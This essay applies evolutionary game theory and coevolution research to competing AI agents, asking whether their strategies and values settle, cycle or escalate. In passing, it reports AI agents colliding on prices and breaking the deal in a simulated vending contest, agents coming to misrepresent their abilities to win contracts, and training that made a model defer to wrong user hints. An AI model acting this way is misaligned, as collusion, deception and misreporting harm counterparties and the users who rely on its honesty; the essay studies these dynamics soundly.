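# Do competing AI agents settle into stable values or escalate without end?

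## Strategies, values and the three ways a competition can run

When adaptive AI systems compete, each system's best move depends on what the others do, and all of them keep changing. For example, if one seller's pricing agent cuts its price and a rival's agent responds, the first agent faces a different market from the one it had adapted to. Biologists use the term coevolution for this process, in which two or more populations, or types within one population, change in ways that alter what is advantageous for the others. The process may settle, cycle or continue in one direction without end. Which of these happens matters for prices and computer security. It would matter much more if AI systems came to hold a large share of the world's power, because competition might then decide which values have influence.

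A 2026 test by the AI safety company Andon Labs shows the process on a small scale. Three AI models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each managed a simulated vending machine for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026).

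Such competitions can run in different ways. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as competing sellers of identical goods. Models that saw the raw history of both sides' prices and named one price each period could keep prices high when they played against copies of themselves. Models that saw only a summary and gave a probability for each possible price drifted down towards the competitive level. In mixed pairs, prices could keep changing without ever settling. One agent set a high price, the other learned to undercut it slightly, and the first then either returned to the price ceiling or briefly cut its price to win customers back.

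### Strategies and values

A strategy is a rule for acting in a contest, and an agent can change its strategy without changing what it wants. An agent's values are what it tends to bring about for its own sake when it is free to choose. Sol proposed a price floor and then broke it, but its values need not have changed, because an agent that cared only about its bank balance would have had reason to do both.

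Values can also change while strategies stay the same. One seller might hold its price at $2.15 because it fears a price war, and another because it will not break an agreement. If the second replaced the first, the price would not change, although the new seller would care about something different. The difference would show only when cheating became safe, such as on the last day of trading. Behaviour under heavy competition is therefore poor evidence about values. When a market ruins every seller that departs from one price, its prices don't show what the sellers would do if they had more freedom.

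### How selection takes hold of AI systems

A population can change even if none of its members does, because some types leave more copies than others. A type's fitness is the rate at which it is copied or gains resources, relative to its rivals. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) takes the requirements for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones (heredity), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential copying). None of these requirements involves genes, and heredity in this sense needs only some likeness between one version and the next, not reproduction.

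Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested all three conditions in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Twenty agents answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds. All ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an agent reads before each task. The experimenters replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose prompts were reworded copies of those used by the five most profitable survivors. When the market fined wrong answers, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged for every token of output (a word or a piece of one), accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and instructions such as "Silence is mandatory" appeared in later prompts. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so the change came entirely from which prompts were copied. In a third version, the experimenters removed and copied agents at random. Accuracy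 rose from 38% to 67%, which could not be distinguished from chance across ten runs, though the rewording itself may have favoured longer working.

Without variation, the process stops. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that an AI system that copies the file holding its weights (the numbers set by training) makes perfect duplicates, which cannot evolve. Hintze therefore had small language models reproduce by writing out a text that was both the program for training their offspring and the material the offspring learned. This process makes errors. Across three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every error was fatal because almost any change breaks a program. After Hintze padded the text with comments that don't affect how the program runs, one error turned "ever" into "evs." and all 20 of the mutant's children inherited it.

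Outside such experiments, the most familiar form of selection is by people. Developers build on the versions that did well, and customers drop agents that fail and copy set-ups that work. The essay *the selfish machine* explains Hendrycks's case by treating GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini as the variation, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 as descent, and the market as what removes the losers. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses "lineage" to mean either the deployed instances of a model family or the successive versions of an agent's configuration. In its model, a lineage leaves no copies if all its instances take the unrewarded action.

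Training is a second route. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce outputs that score well, and whatever goes along with a good score spreads too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the average level $T$ of any trait changes in a training step by

$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s],$$

where $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. The first term is selection: the trait rises if outputs that show it gain probability. The second covers changes in the trait score of the same output, and is zero for anything an observer can read off the output itself. This is the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970. To test it, Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on multiple-choice sums that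 came with a user's hint, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right half the time or more, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. The reward had never asked for deference to users.

Agents can also rewrite their own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and others in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and revised their own prompts. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. This change happened within individual agents and did not require one to displace another. How far any of this amounts to evolution in today's AI industry is disputed. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) defends a warning that Maarten Boudry considers overstated.

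### Nash equilibrium and the replicator equation

In most of these contests no strategy is good or bad on its own. Take the vending machines again and suppose, for simplicity, that 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and split evenly when prices tie. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and makes $19.50. A seller that goes down to $2.14 sells all 90 and makes $57.60. The agreed floor therefore fails the test that defines a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies, one for each competitor, from which nobody can gain by changing alone. The same reasoning knocks out $2.14, then $2.13, and so on down to $1.51, where each seller makes 30 cents a day and a further cut would bring in nothing. (All three charging exactly $1.50 is an equilibrium too, since a seller that raised its price would lose every customer and still earn nothing.)

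An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and adapting agents may never reach one. When the same sellers meet repeatedly, far more outcomes can last, including prices close to a monopolist's, because each seller can answer a price cut with a deeper one later. Bichler and colleagues call the theory of repeated games an existence theory because it identifies outcomes that could persist without predicting which one a given learning process will find. In their baseline runs, which used ordinary learning algorithms instead of language models, the outcome depended on the algorithm. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 markets without an algorithm named UCB had reached the competitive region, while two copies of UCB playing each other stayed near the price ceiling.

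To follow a population through time, theorists use the replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of the population that plays strategy $i$, let $f_i$ be the payoff of that strategy, and let $\bar f$ be the average payoff across the population. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f).$$

In words, a type's share grows in proportion to its present size and to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

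Selection depends on relative payoff, so it can make a whole population poorer. Suppose agents meet in pairs. Two that keep a price agreement earn 3 each, an undercutter that meets a keeper earns 5 and leaves the keeper with 0, and two undercutters earn 1 each. If 10% of agents are undercutters at the start, an undercutter can expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6, a keeper 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and the average is 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.89. The undercutters' share grows at a rate of 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.89) = 0.171, so after a tenth of a unit of time they make up about 11.7% of the population. By the time they reach 90%, an undercutter earns only 1.4 and the average has fallen to 1.29, but their share still grows because the remaining keepers earn 0.3.

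AI developers have begun to use equations of this family in practice. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses one to forecast which of a model's behaviours reinforcement learning will amplify. If a fraction $\pi$ of outputs shows a behaviour, and those outputs score $g$ standard deviations above the alternatives, the behaviour's log-odds $L$ (the logarithm of its share divided by the remaining share) follow

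$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

with $\kappa\eta$ a constant of the training recipe. In the textbook equation with two types, log-odds rise at a rate equal to the payoff advantage, however rare the type is. The extra factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ slows rare behaviours down: for the same advantage, one that appears in 1% of outputs moves about 25 times more slowly than one that appears in half. Reflection fitted the constant on a single run, and a companion equation for the reward then predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. These forecasts concern behaviours within one model, with $g$ measured once at the start. In a contest between agents the advantage itself shifts as rivals respond, and that shifting is what makes the long run hard to predict.

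### Settling, cycling, escalating and mere turnover

A competition has settled when the mix of strategies stops changing and recovers from small disturbances. Everyone may end up playing the same strategy, or several strategies may persist in fixed proportions. The best-known case is an evolutionarily stable strategy, which no rare alternative can invade once it is common. A competition can settle regardless of who benefits, so a market with a stable price has settled whether that price is high or near cost.

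A competition cycles when strategies that declined become common again. The usual cause is an intransitive contest, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock–paper–scissors. Male side-blotched lizards have three mating types whose numbers rise and fall in this way.

In escalation, or an arms race, both sides' traits keep rising. A textbook example is the Japanese camellia, which has a thick fruit wall, and the weevil that bores into the fruit with its long snout.

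In a fourth pattern, which is easy to mistake for escalation, new types keep replacing old ones without any overall improvement, and the old types need not return. In both cases the latest round shows a new version beating the previous one. Testing the newest version against older ones shows which is happening. The agents have been improving if the newest version beats all the earlier ones, and the oldest most easily, but not if it beats last month's version and struggles against one from a year ago.

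Competing agents may be settling into one way of behaving even while new ones keep defeating old ones. In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a language model wrote programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer, and over successive rounds evolved new programs to defeat earlier ones. The programs tended to converge on a single general-purpose way of behaving.

### The Red Queen

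In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen gave the best-known account of how competitors can keep changing without getting ahead. The fossil record seemed to show that a group's chance of extinction did not depend on how long it had survived, which is odd if species get steadily better adapted. Van Valen proposed that every improvement in one species makes life harder for those it interacts with. They adapt in turn, so all must keep evolving to hold their position, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who must run to stay in place. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) notes that later researchers questioned the fossil evidence. The proposed mechanism nevertheless remained in use, and "Red Queen dynamics" now means continual change that leaves competitors no better off relative to one another.

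Brockhurst and colleagues distinguish three modes, according to what decides an encounter between an exploiter, such as a parasite or predator, and its victim.

| Mode | When the exploiter wins | Course of change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluctuating | Its type matches the victim's | Common victim types lose ground and rare ones gain, so frequencies oscillate | Freshwater snails and parasitic flukes |
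| Escalatory | Its trait exceeds the victim's on a single scale | Both traits rise | Poisonous newts and garter snakes |
| Chase | Its traits come close to the victim's on many scales at once | The victim moves away in any open direction and the exploiter follows | Lodgepole pine cones and crossbills' beaks |

The fluctuating mode is a form of cycling, and the chase comes closest to turnover without progress. The escalatory mode is an arms race while it lasts, but it can end in a balance or in one side's extinction. If extreme traits begin to do more harm than good, both sides may evolve back to milder ones and then escalate again. The same pair of species can also move from one mode to another. In laboratory cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a virus that infects it, resistance and infectivity first rose together. Later, types with different specific resistances kept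 replacing one another while the overall level of resistance stayed flat. Brockhurst and colleagues class that later phase as fluctuating, so turnover can occur in that mode as well as in the chase.

They also doubt that ordinary competition sustains Red Queen dynamics. Species that compete for the same resource tend to grow apart, which weakens the competition, whereas a parasite and its host cannot avoid each other and have roughly equal stakes. If this reasoning applies to AI, systems that attack and defend computer networks are more likely to keep changing endlessly than two sellers, who can always move into different goods.

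### Multipolar scenarios and value drift

This matters for values mainly in a multipolar scenario, where many AI systems or their owners hold power and none can dictate to the rest. Hendrycks thinks many systems are more likely than one, because capable AI is spreading gradually among many people and organizations, and armies, companies and private users want systems fitted to their own purposes. If one developer's system did dominate, that developer's intentions could shape the values of nearly every powerful AI, whereas with many rivals no one decides the overall mix of values.

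Value drift is a change over time in which values have influence in a population. It can happen because agents change their values or because some agents gain influence relative to others. Counting how many agents use each strategy is not enough to detect it. If every agent in the undercutting example wants only profit, and keepers switch as soon as they see that undercutting is profitable, undercutters can go from 10% to 90% of the population without any change in values. Now suppose that keepers value honouring agreements for its own sake and never switch, but owners replace them with copies of the undercutters, who don't hold that value. The share of undercutters can rise along the same curve, but the share of agents that hold the value falls from 90% to 10%.

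## The view that competition settles into stable strategies

Many animals carry weapons that could kill a rival, yet most of their fights end in display or retreat. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price explained this without assuming that animals hold back for the good of their species. A way of fighting that works well while it is rare may work badly once it is common, and this can keep a population at a stable mix of strategies. The same reasoning is a reason to expect competing AI systems to settle into stable strategies.

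### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Maynard Smith and Price turned resistance to rare invaders into an exact test. Let $E(S,T)$ be what an agent earns by playing $S$ against an opponent that plays $T$. Then $S$ is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative $T$, either

$$E(S,S) > E(T,S)$$

or

$$E(S,S) = E(T,S) \quad\text{and}\quad E(S,T) > E(T,T).$$

A rare newcomer meets $S$ almost every time, so it dies out if it earns less against $S$ than $S$ earns against itself. If both earn the same against $S$, the outcome depends on the rare meetings with newcomers, and the newcomer still dies out if $S$ earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

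This is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. If a bottle costs each seller $1.50 and they all charge $1.50, they are in a Nash equilibrium. But if sellers meet in pairs, a rare seller charging $2 does no worse against the $1.50 sellers than they do against each other, and two $2 sellers that meet make a profit, so charging $2 can spread.

The standard example is a game called Hawk-Dove. Two agents want a prize worth 4. A hawk fights until it wins or is hurt, and an injury is worth −10. A dove makes a show of strength and gives way if attacked. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3, while two doves can expect 2 each.

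| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| A hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| A dove earns | 0 | 2 |

A lone hawk among doves earns more than they do, as does a lone dove among hawks, so neither strategy can keep the other out. If a share $p$ of the population are hawks, a hawk earns $4 - 7p$ on average and a dove $2 - 2p$. These are equal when $p = 0.4$, which is the prize divided by the cost of injury.

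Any departure from 40% corrects itself. If hawks rise to 50% of the population, they earn 0.5 each against the doves' 1, and their share falls. At 30% they earn 1.9 against 1.4, and it rises. Put into the replicator equation, these payoffs give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)(2-5p),$$

which is positive below 40% and negative above it, so every population that starts with some of each type ends up at the same mix.

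A population could also reach this balance if every agent fought 40% of the time. Every strategy earns 1.2 against such opponents, so a newcomer that fights with some other probability $q$ ties with them. But the 40% strategy earns $5(0.4-q)^2$ more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself, so it meets the definition. Someone who only counted fights could not tell this population from one with 40% committed hawks. If hawks and doves care about different things and neither type ever switches, the pressure that restores the mix of strategies also preserves both sets of values. That pressure doesn't preserve different sets of values if every agent fights 40% of the time.

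### Games in which adapting agents settle

With more strategies, convergence is harder to guarantee, but mathematicians have proved it for some broad classes of game. In a potential game, for example, a single quantity reflects every agent's incentives. When one agent changes its strategy alone, that quantity changes by the same amount as the agent's payoff.

Suppose ten agents choose between two servers, and each waits as many seconds as there are agents on its server. Eight start on one server and two on the other. For each server, add up the whole numbers from 1 to the number of agents on it, which gives 36 + 3 = 39. An agent that leaves the crowded server cuts its wait from 8 seconds to 3, and the total also falls by 5, to 34. Two more moves lower it to 31 and then 30, which leaves five agents on each server, and no agent gains by moving again. Since every selfish move lowers the total,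 and there are a limited number of ways to arrange ten agents, the moves must end.

The proof depends on agents moving one at a time. If all eight agents left the crowded server together, the other would have a queue of ten, and all ten would then have reason to move to the empty server.

In other contests, agents adjust an amount, such as how much they spend. Let $x$ list everyone's amounts, and let $v_i(x)$ be the rate at which agent $i$'s payoff would rise if it increased its own. The game is strictly monotone if, for any two different lists $x$ and $y$,

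$$\sum_i (x_i - y_i)\,\bigl(v_i(x) - v_i(y)\bigr) < 0.$$

Roughly, pushing the amounts in any direction weakens the overall incentive to push further that way. A game with this property has at most one equilibrium. If it has one, agents that keep adjusting in proportion to their own incentives get steadily closer to it.

This class includes some contests between enemies. Say an attacker spends $a$ and a defender spends $b$, with incentives $10 - a - b$ and $a - b$. More defence makes attacking less worthwhile, more attack makes defending more worthwhile, and each side finds extra effort more costly the more it already makes. Both incentives are zero when each spends 5. Away from that point, the two sides' effects on each other cancel out, and their rising costs pull them in:

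$$\frac{d}{dt}\left[(a-5)^2 + (b-5)^2\right] = -2\left[(a-5)^2 + (b-5)^2\right].$$

The agents spiral into the balance point. If costs did not rise with effort, so that the incentives were $5 - b$ and $a - 5$, they would circle it forever at a constant distance. Convergence also depends on small adjustments, because agents that overreact to each other can spiral outwards.

A weaker guarantee covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single strategy throughout. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero. If both players are no-regret learners, their average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

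To prove this, suppose the first player has won $u$ per round on average, and each player's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ per round. Then no strategy would have earned the first player more than $u + \varepsilon$ against the second player's average strategy, and no strategy of the second player would have held the first below $u - \varepsilon$ against the first player's average strategy. So if both played their average strategies, neither could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ per round by switching to another.

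But an average can be steady while the strategies behind it keep changing. Two learners playing rock, paper, scissors may each play every move a third of the time over a year, yet on most days favour one move and lose to a rival who knows which. Theorists have proved that strategies do not converge under many common learning rules. This is harmless for someone training a poker program, who can deploy the average strategy. Deployed agents, however, play their current strategies against each other, not the average. If one type's share of the population swings close to zero, that type may also disappear, along with any values that only its members held. With three or more players, or where both sides can gain, low regret does not guarantee that even average play approaches an equilibrium.

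### Ecosystems that keep evolving or come to rest

A world of many AI systems would look more like an ecosystem than a two-player game, and biologists have asked whether ecosystems settle. In 1984 Nils Stenseth and Maynard Smith modelled an ecosystem in which every species has a "lag load", the distance between the species and the best-adapted form it could reach in its present surroundings (Vermeij and Roopnarine, 2013, *Reining in the Red Queen*). The greater the lag, the faster the species evolves. But, as in Van Valen's account, an improvement in one species increases the lag of the others.

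Simple arithmetic for two species shows what is at stake. Suppose each closes its lag $L$ at a rate $k$, and each unit of progress by one sets the other back by $\beta$ units. If their lags are equal,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -kL + \beta kL = -k(1-\beta)L.$$

When $\beta$ is below 1, both lags shrink to nothing and evolution stops. When it is exactly 1, the species keep evolving forever but their lags don't shrink. When it is above 1, the lags keep growing. The 1984 model, which had many species and let their number change, also allowed either endless evolution or stasis, depending on how the species affected one another. Wortel, Peters and Stenseth (2019) note in *Coupled fast and slow feedbacks lead to continual evolution* that the model did not translate the conditions for each outcome into ecological terms.

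Rosenzweig and colleagues (1987) gave one answer in *Red queens and ESS*. They first made endless evolution easier to obtain in their model, which produced it once they ruled out lags that grow without limit. They then questioned whether it could happen in nature. Endless progress requires a trait that can increase without limit and is always better when it does, but improving a real trait usually makes another one worse. A species therefore stops progressing once it reaches the best compromise, apart from occasional bursts when it finds a way around one of these trade-offs. When they removed unlimited traits from a predator-prey model, its prediction changed from endless progress to stasis.

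Jan Martin Nordbotten and Stenseth found another answer in 2016. If every pair of species affect each other equally, stasis is the usual result. If the effects are unequal, or run in opposite directions as they do between parasite and host, evolution may continue, and it becomes more likely to do so as the asymmetry grows. (Brockhurst and colleagues, who think symmetry helps to sustain Red Queen dynamics, mean something else by the word: that selection acts about equally strongly on both sides. A parasite and its host can be symmetric in that sense while one gains what the other loses.)

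Symmetry matters here for much the same reason as in potential games. Mahadevan and Fisher (2024), in *Continual Evolution in Nonreciprocal Ecological Models*, point out that many well-studied ecological models have a quantity that can only rise as the community evolves. This quantity exists only when interactions are symmetric, and they regard these models as special cases. In their own simulations, they added new strains one at a time, and extinct strains never returned. When strains competed through shared resources, any asymmetry led to endless turnover, in which newcomers' chances of success stopped falling. When strains affected one another directly and the asymmetry was weak, evolution kept slowing down, and a handful of strains came to make up much of the community. They call this the "oligarch" phase.

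Simpler models can settle under more asymmetry than complex ones. *On evolution under asymmetric competition* reports a single resting point when the asymmetry between species is fairly weak, and several resting points or endless cycles when it is stronger. The number of traits and resources probably explains part of the difference, since a complex community gives a newcomer more ways to gain an advantage. This counts against the view that AI systems will settle, because they can differ from one another in many ways.

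The fossil record is more favourable to this view. Vermeij and Roopnarine cite evidence that species often stay much the same for tens of thousands to millions of years, and argue that most adaptations are good enough over a wide range of conditions. They also analysed a game in which each of three species pushes the others' traits up or down. Each of the six influences can go either way, which gives 64 arrangements. All three species keep changing in one direction in only three of these arrangements. Two species do so in another eight, and none does in the remaining 53.

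That count is weaker evidence than it looks. It gives every arrangement the same weight, however rare in nature, and it treats a trait that swings back and forth as stasis because its average doesn't change, so some of the 53 are cycles. Vermeij and Roopnarine also think that bursts of adaptation come when resources expand and the usual trade-offs loosen. If they are right, stasis is unlikely in an industry whose computing power keeps growing.

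The speed of correction also matters. In Hawk-Dove, an increase in hawks lowers their payoff at once. Wortel and colleagues studied a species with two types, each of which does better the more common it is. One type also provokes a harmful response that builds up over time, as when a plant develops defences against the insects that feed on it. They proved that if this response and mutation between the types are slow enough, the population will switch back and forth for ever from almost any starting point. In their simulations, the population settled when the response was fast and mutation was frequent. Their example of a slow response is flu vaccination, because the vaccine against a common virus arrives only in the following season. Rules or security patches that arrive long after an AI agent's tactic has become common could also keep agents switching between tactics.

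It can also be hard to tell whether a population has settled. Bonachela, Wortel and Stenseth (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, simulated three strains of bacteria, each of which inhibited the next in a circle. Even in this arrangement, the strains stopped evolving when the inhibition responded only weakly to changes in the strain causing it. In other runs they looked almost static at first and then began to oscillate strongly, in one case after about 100,000 simulated days. Similarly, a market of AI agents that seems stable after 25 rounds, the length of the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, may not have settled.

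### Several stable states, and strategies nobody has tried

Even if a population is sure to settle, theory may not predict where. An example is the earlier price-agreement game, now with each pair meeting ten times. At each meeting, two keepers get 3 each, two undercutters get 1 each, and an undercutter gets 5 against a keeper, who gets 0. A copycat (the strategy known as Tit for Tat) keeps the agreement at the first meeting and then copies its opponent's previous move.

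| Total over ten meetings | Against a copycat | Against an undercutter |
|---|---|---|
| A copycat earns | 30 | 9 |
| An undercutter earns | 14 | 10 |

Each strategy is stable against the other. Copycats take over if they start with more than one seventeenth of the population, about 6%, and die out if they start with less. A small difference at the start can therefore leave agents earning 30 each in one population and 10 each in another, even if both populations have the same rules and the same types of agents available.

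A stable state isn't necessarily a good one. In Hawk-Dove, everyone earns 1.2 at the stable mix when the prize is 4, but a population of doves would earn 2 each. A bigger prize can make the outcome worse. If the prize is 12 and an injury still means a loss of 10, a hawk can expect 1 against another hawk, while a dove would get 0, so the whole population turns to fighting. Each member then earns less than when the prize was 4, and far less than the 6 that doves would each earn by sharing.

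A strategy can be shown to be stable only against the alternatives someone has considered. Copycats can resist undercutters, but suppose a developer writes an agent that behaves like a copycat for nine meetings and always undercuts at the tenth. It earns 32 against a copycat, while a copycat earns only 30 against another copycat, so the new agent spreads. An agent that starts undercutting at the ninth meeting then has an advantage over that one, and so on back towards the first meeting.

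Even agents that always keep the agreement can upset the balance. Among copycats, they earn exactly as much as the copycats do, so their share of the population can drift up. Once it passes about 44%, a rare undercutter earns more than 30 and can spread.

*Evolution to alternative levels of stable diversity leaves areas of niche space* (Rubin, Ispolatov and Doebeli, 2021) presents a biological model in which whether a community keeps evolving can depend on the size of the changes introduced. When species competed symmetrically in a roughly square space of two traits, a single ancestor split into 16 species in a four-by-four grid and evolution stopped. When competition was asymmetric, communities often got stuck with fewer species, sometimes cycling among the same forms. Small mutations could not get them out of this state, but large mutations or new species from outside could. Releasing a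 new AI model is more like introducing a new species than like a small mutation. For the same reason, the convergence of the Core War programs in *Digital Red Queen* is evidence only about the kinds of program that the language model wrote.

Stable strategies do not imply stable values either. If copycats that fear retaliation and copycats that care about keeping their word always act alike, they score the same against every opponent, so competition cannot favour either group. The mix of the two could then change by chance, or because developers copied one group for an unrelated reason.

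## The view that competing strategies keep cycling

In Hawk-Dove, a strategy does worse when it becomes too common, because hawks meet more hawks and get injured. In rock-paper-scissors, a strategy that becomes common helps the one that beats it. When rock is common, paper spreads, and once paper is common, scissors spreads. Each shift corrects one imbalance but creates another, so the population keeps cycling.

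### Rock-paper-scissors under the replicator equation

Suppose agents meet in pairs and a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie nothing. Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of the population that play rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so it earns $s - p$ on average. Every win is someone else's loss, so the average payoff across the population is zero, and the replicator equation becomes

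$$\frac{dr}{dt} = r(s-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(r-s), \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = s(p-r).$$

If the shares start at 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, rock players earn −0.1 each, paper players 0.3 and scissors players −0.2. These payoffs are also the three growth rates, and they always add up to zero, so the product of the shares, $rps$, never changes. Here it is 0.03, a little below the maximum of 1/27 at equal shares. The points with a product of 0.03 form a closed loop around the balanced mix. The population travels round this loop forever, with each share swinging between about 18% and 52%. A shock moves the population to another loop, and it has no tendency to return to the first.

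This perfect balance depends on wins and losses being equally large. If a win pays $a$ and a loss costs $b$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(rps) = \frac{a-b}{2}\left[(r-p)^2 + (p-s)^2 + (s-r)^2\right].$$

The bracket is positive unless all three shares are equal. When a win adds more to the score than a loss subtracts, the product rises towards its maximum, so the population spirals in to the balanced mix. When a loss subtracts more than a win adds, the product falls towards zero and the population spirals out, spending longer and longer periods as almost all rock, almost all paper or almost all scissors. From the starting shares above, the product at first rises by 7% per unit of time if a win scores 2 and a loss scores −1, and falls by 7% if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2.

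An agent that plays each move a third of the time earns $(a-b)/3$ against any population. If a win gains more than a loss takes away, this is more than the average payoff in any unbalanced population, so the balanced mix is an evolutionarily stable strategy.

If agents never switch strategies and each strategy's players share a distinctive value, that value's influence rises and falls with the strategy's share of the population. When the cycle returns to its starting point, each strategy's share averages exactly a third over the cycle. Rock's share ends the cycle where it began, so scissors and paper must have the same average share, and the same argument applies to the other pairs. A value could therefore fall to 18% of the population at one time and reach 52% at another without any lasting change.

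### Learners that return to where they began

The replicator equation can also describe two learners that adjust how often they use each strategy. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a family of methods that includes this case. Each learner keeps a running total of what each strategy would have earned. It then plays the mix of strategies with the highest score after subtracting a penalty for concentrating on a few of them. One common choice of penalty gives the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares.

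They proved that if such learners play a two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every strategy, play almost always returns as close as one likes to its starting point, infinitely often. This is called Poincaré recurrence. The proof combines two facts:

- What a strategy earns depends on the opponent's mix and not on how often the learner uses it. As a result, a cloud of possible starting scores may change shape over time but keeps its volume, so it cannot shrink to a single point.
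- One quantity stays fixed and keeps the gaps between scores from growing without limit. For the replicator equation, *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) gives it as a weighted sum of the learners' distances from equilibrium, in a standard measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence. In the one-population game above, fixing that distance is the same as fixing the product of the shares.

Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that motion with these two properties must keep coming back.

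The result holds even if the learners use different penalties, and it extends to networks of competitors in which each linked pair plays a zero-sum game. In a two-player game with no equilibrium that uses every strategy, some strategies die out and the rest keep cycling. Play settles only if the game has a single equilibrium and each player uses one strategy in it. These are all no-regret learners, so low regret doesn't show that play has settled.

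Recurrence also makes progress hard to measure. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) points out that no continuous property of a recurrent population can keep changing in one direction, since the population eventually returns almost to its starting state. A score that depends on the current mix of strategies may climb for months. Researchers often treat such a climb as evidence that the population is moving in a lasting direction, but the score must later fall back.

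Real agents update in steps, which can turn a circle into an outward spiral. Suppose the agents' incentives point at right angles to the line between their current strategies and the equilibrium. If they move in a straight line by a tenth of their distance from equilibrium, then by Pythagoras' theorem they end up √1.01 times as far away as before, or about 0.5% further. After 100 such steps, they are 64% further away than when they started.

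*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) proved that play is chaotic in zero-sum games when players learn by multiplicative weights, the step-by-step counterpart of the replicator equation. Tiny differences in the starting scores grow exponentially, even if the two players use different learning methods or slowly reduce their step sizes. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2020) showed that in rock-paper-scissors, some starting points arbitrarily close to playing each move a third of the time lead each player to use a single move almost exclusively for a long time. Play later leaves that state but repeatedly approaches such extremes again. *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (2025) reports that noise makes play drift towards the edges of the strategy space in games where it would otherwise keep returning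 close to its starting point.

Cycles also occur where one side's gain isn't the other's loss. In 1964 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley described a game much like rock-paper-scissors. In one version, the winner gets 1, and a loser or a tied player gets 0. If two players start with rock against paper, the rock player does better by switching to scissors, the other then switches to rock, the first to paper, and so on through six combinations, none of them a tie. In a single population, play would spiral in towards the equilibrium, an even mix of the three moves, since wins outweigh losses. With two separate learners, that equilibrium is unstable and play moves out towards the six-step cycle. Together the players earn 1 a round on the cycle but only two-thirds at the equilibrium, where a third of rounds are ties.

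In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) extended Shapley's result. They showed that a cycle of combinations attracts nearby play, whatever the exact payoffs, if no player ever gains by switching to something off the cycle. They also proved that a cycle is stable under the replicator equation exactly when it is stable among players who keep moving towards their best reply, so such cycles aren't peculiar to one way of learning.

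### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* that no learning rule of a certain broad kind can always reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The rule may change the players' mixed strategies in any continuous way, even one that is not selfish or sensible. It must leave them unchanged at every Nash equilibrium, and it must have a measure of the remaining distance to equilibrium that falls everywhere else and has the same value at all equilibria in a connected group.

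The counterexample is a game with three strategies for each player. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

1A is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching. The column player can move to C without losing anything, which gives 1C, another equilibrium. Further moves of this kind, by one player at a time, lead through 2C, 2B, 3B and 3A back to 1A. Every mixture along the way is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring. Because the ring encloses a hole and the space of all mixed strategies has none, a rule that leaves equilibria in place cannot carry every starting point smoothly onto the ring, just as a drumskin cannot be pulled out to its rim without tearing.

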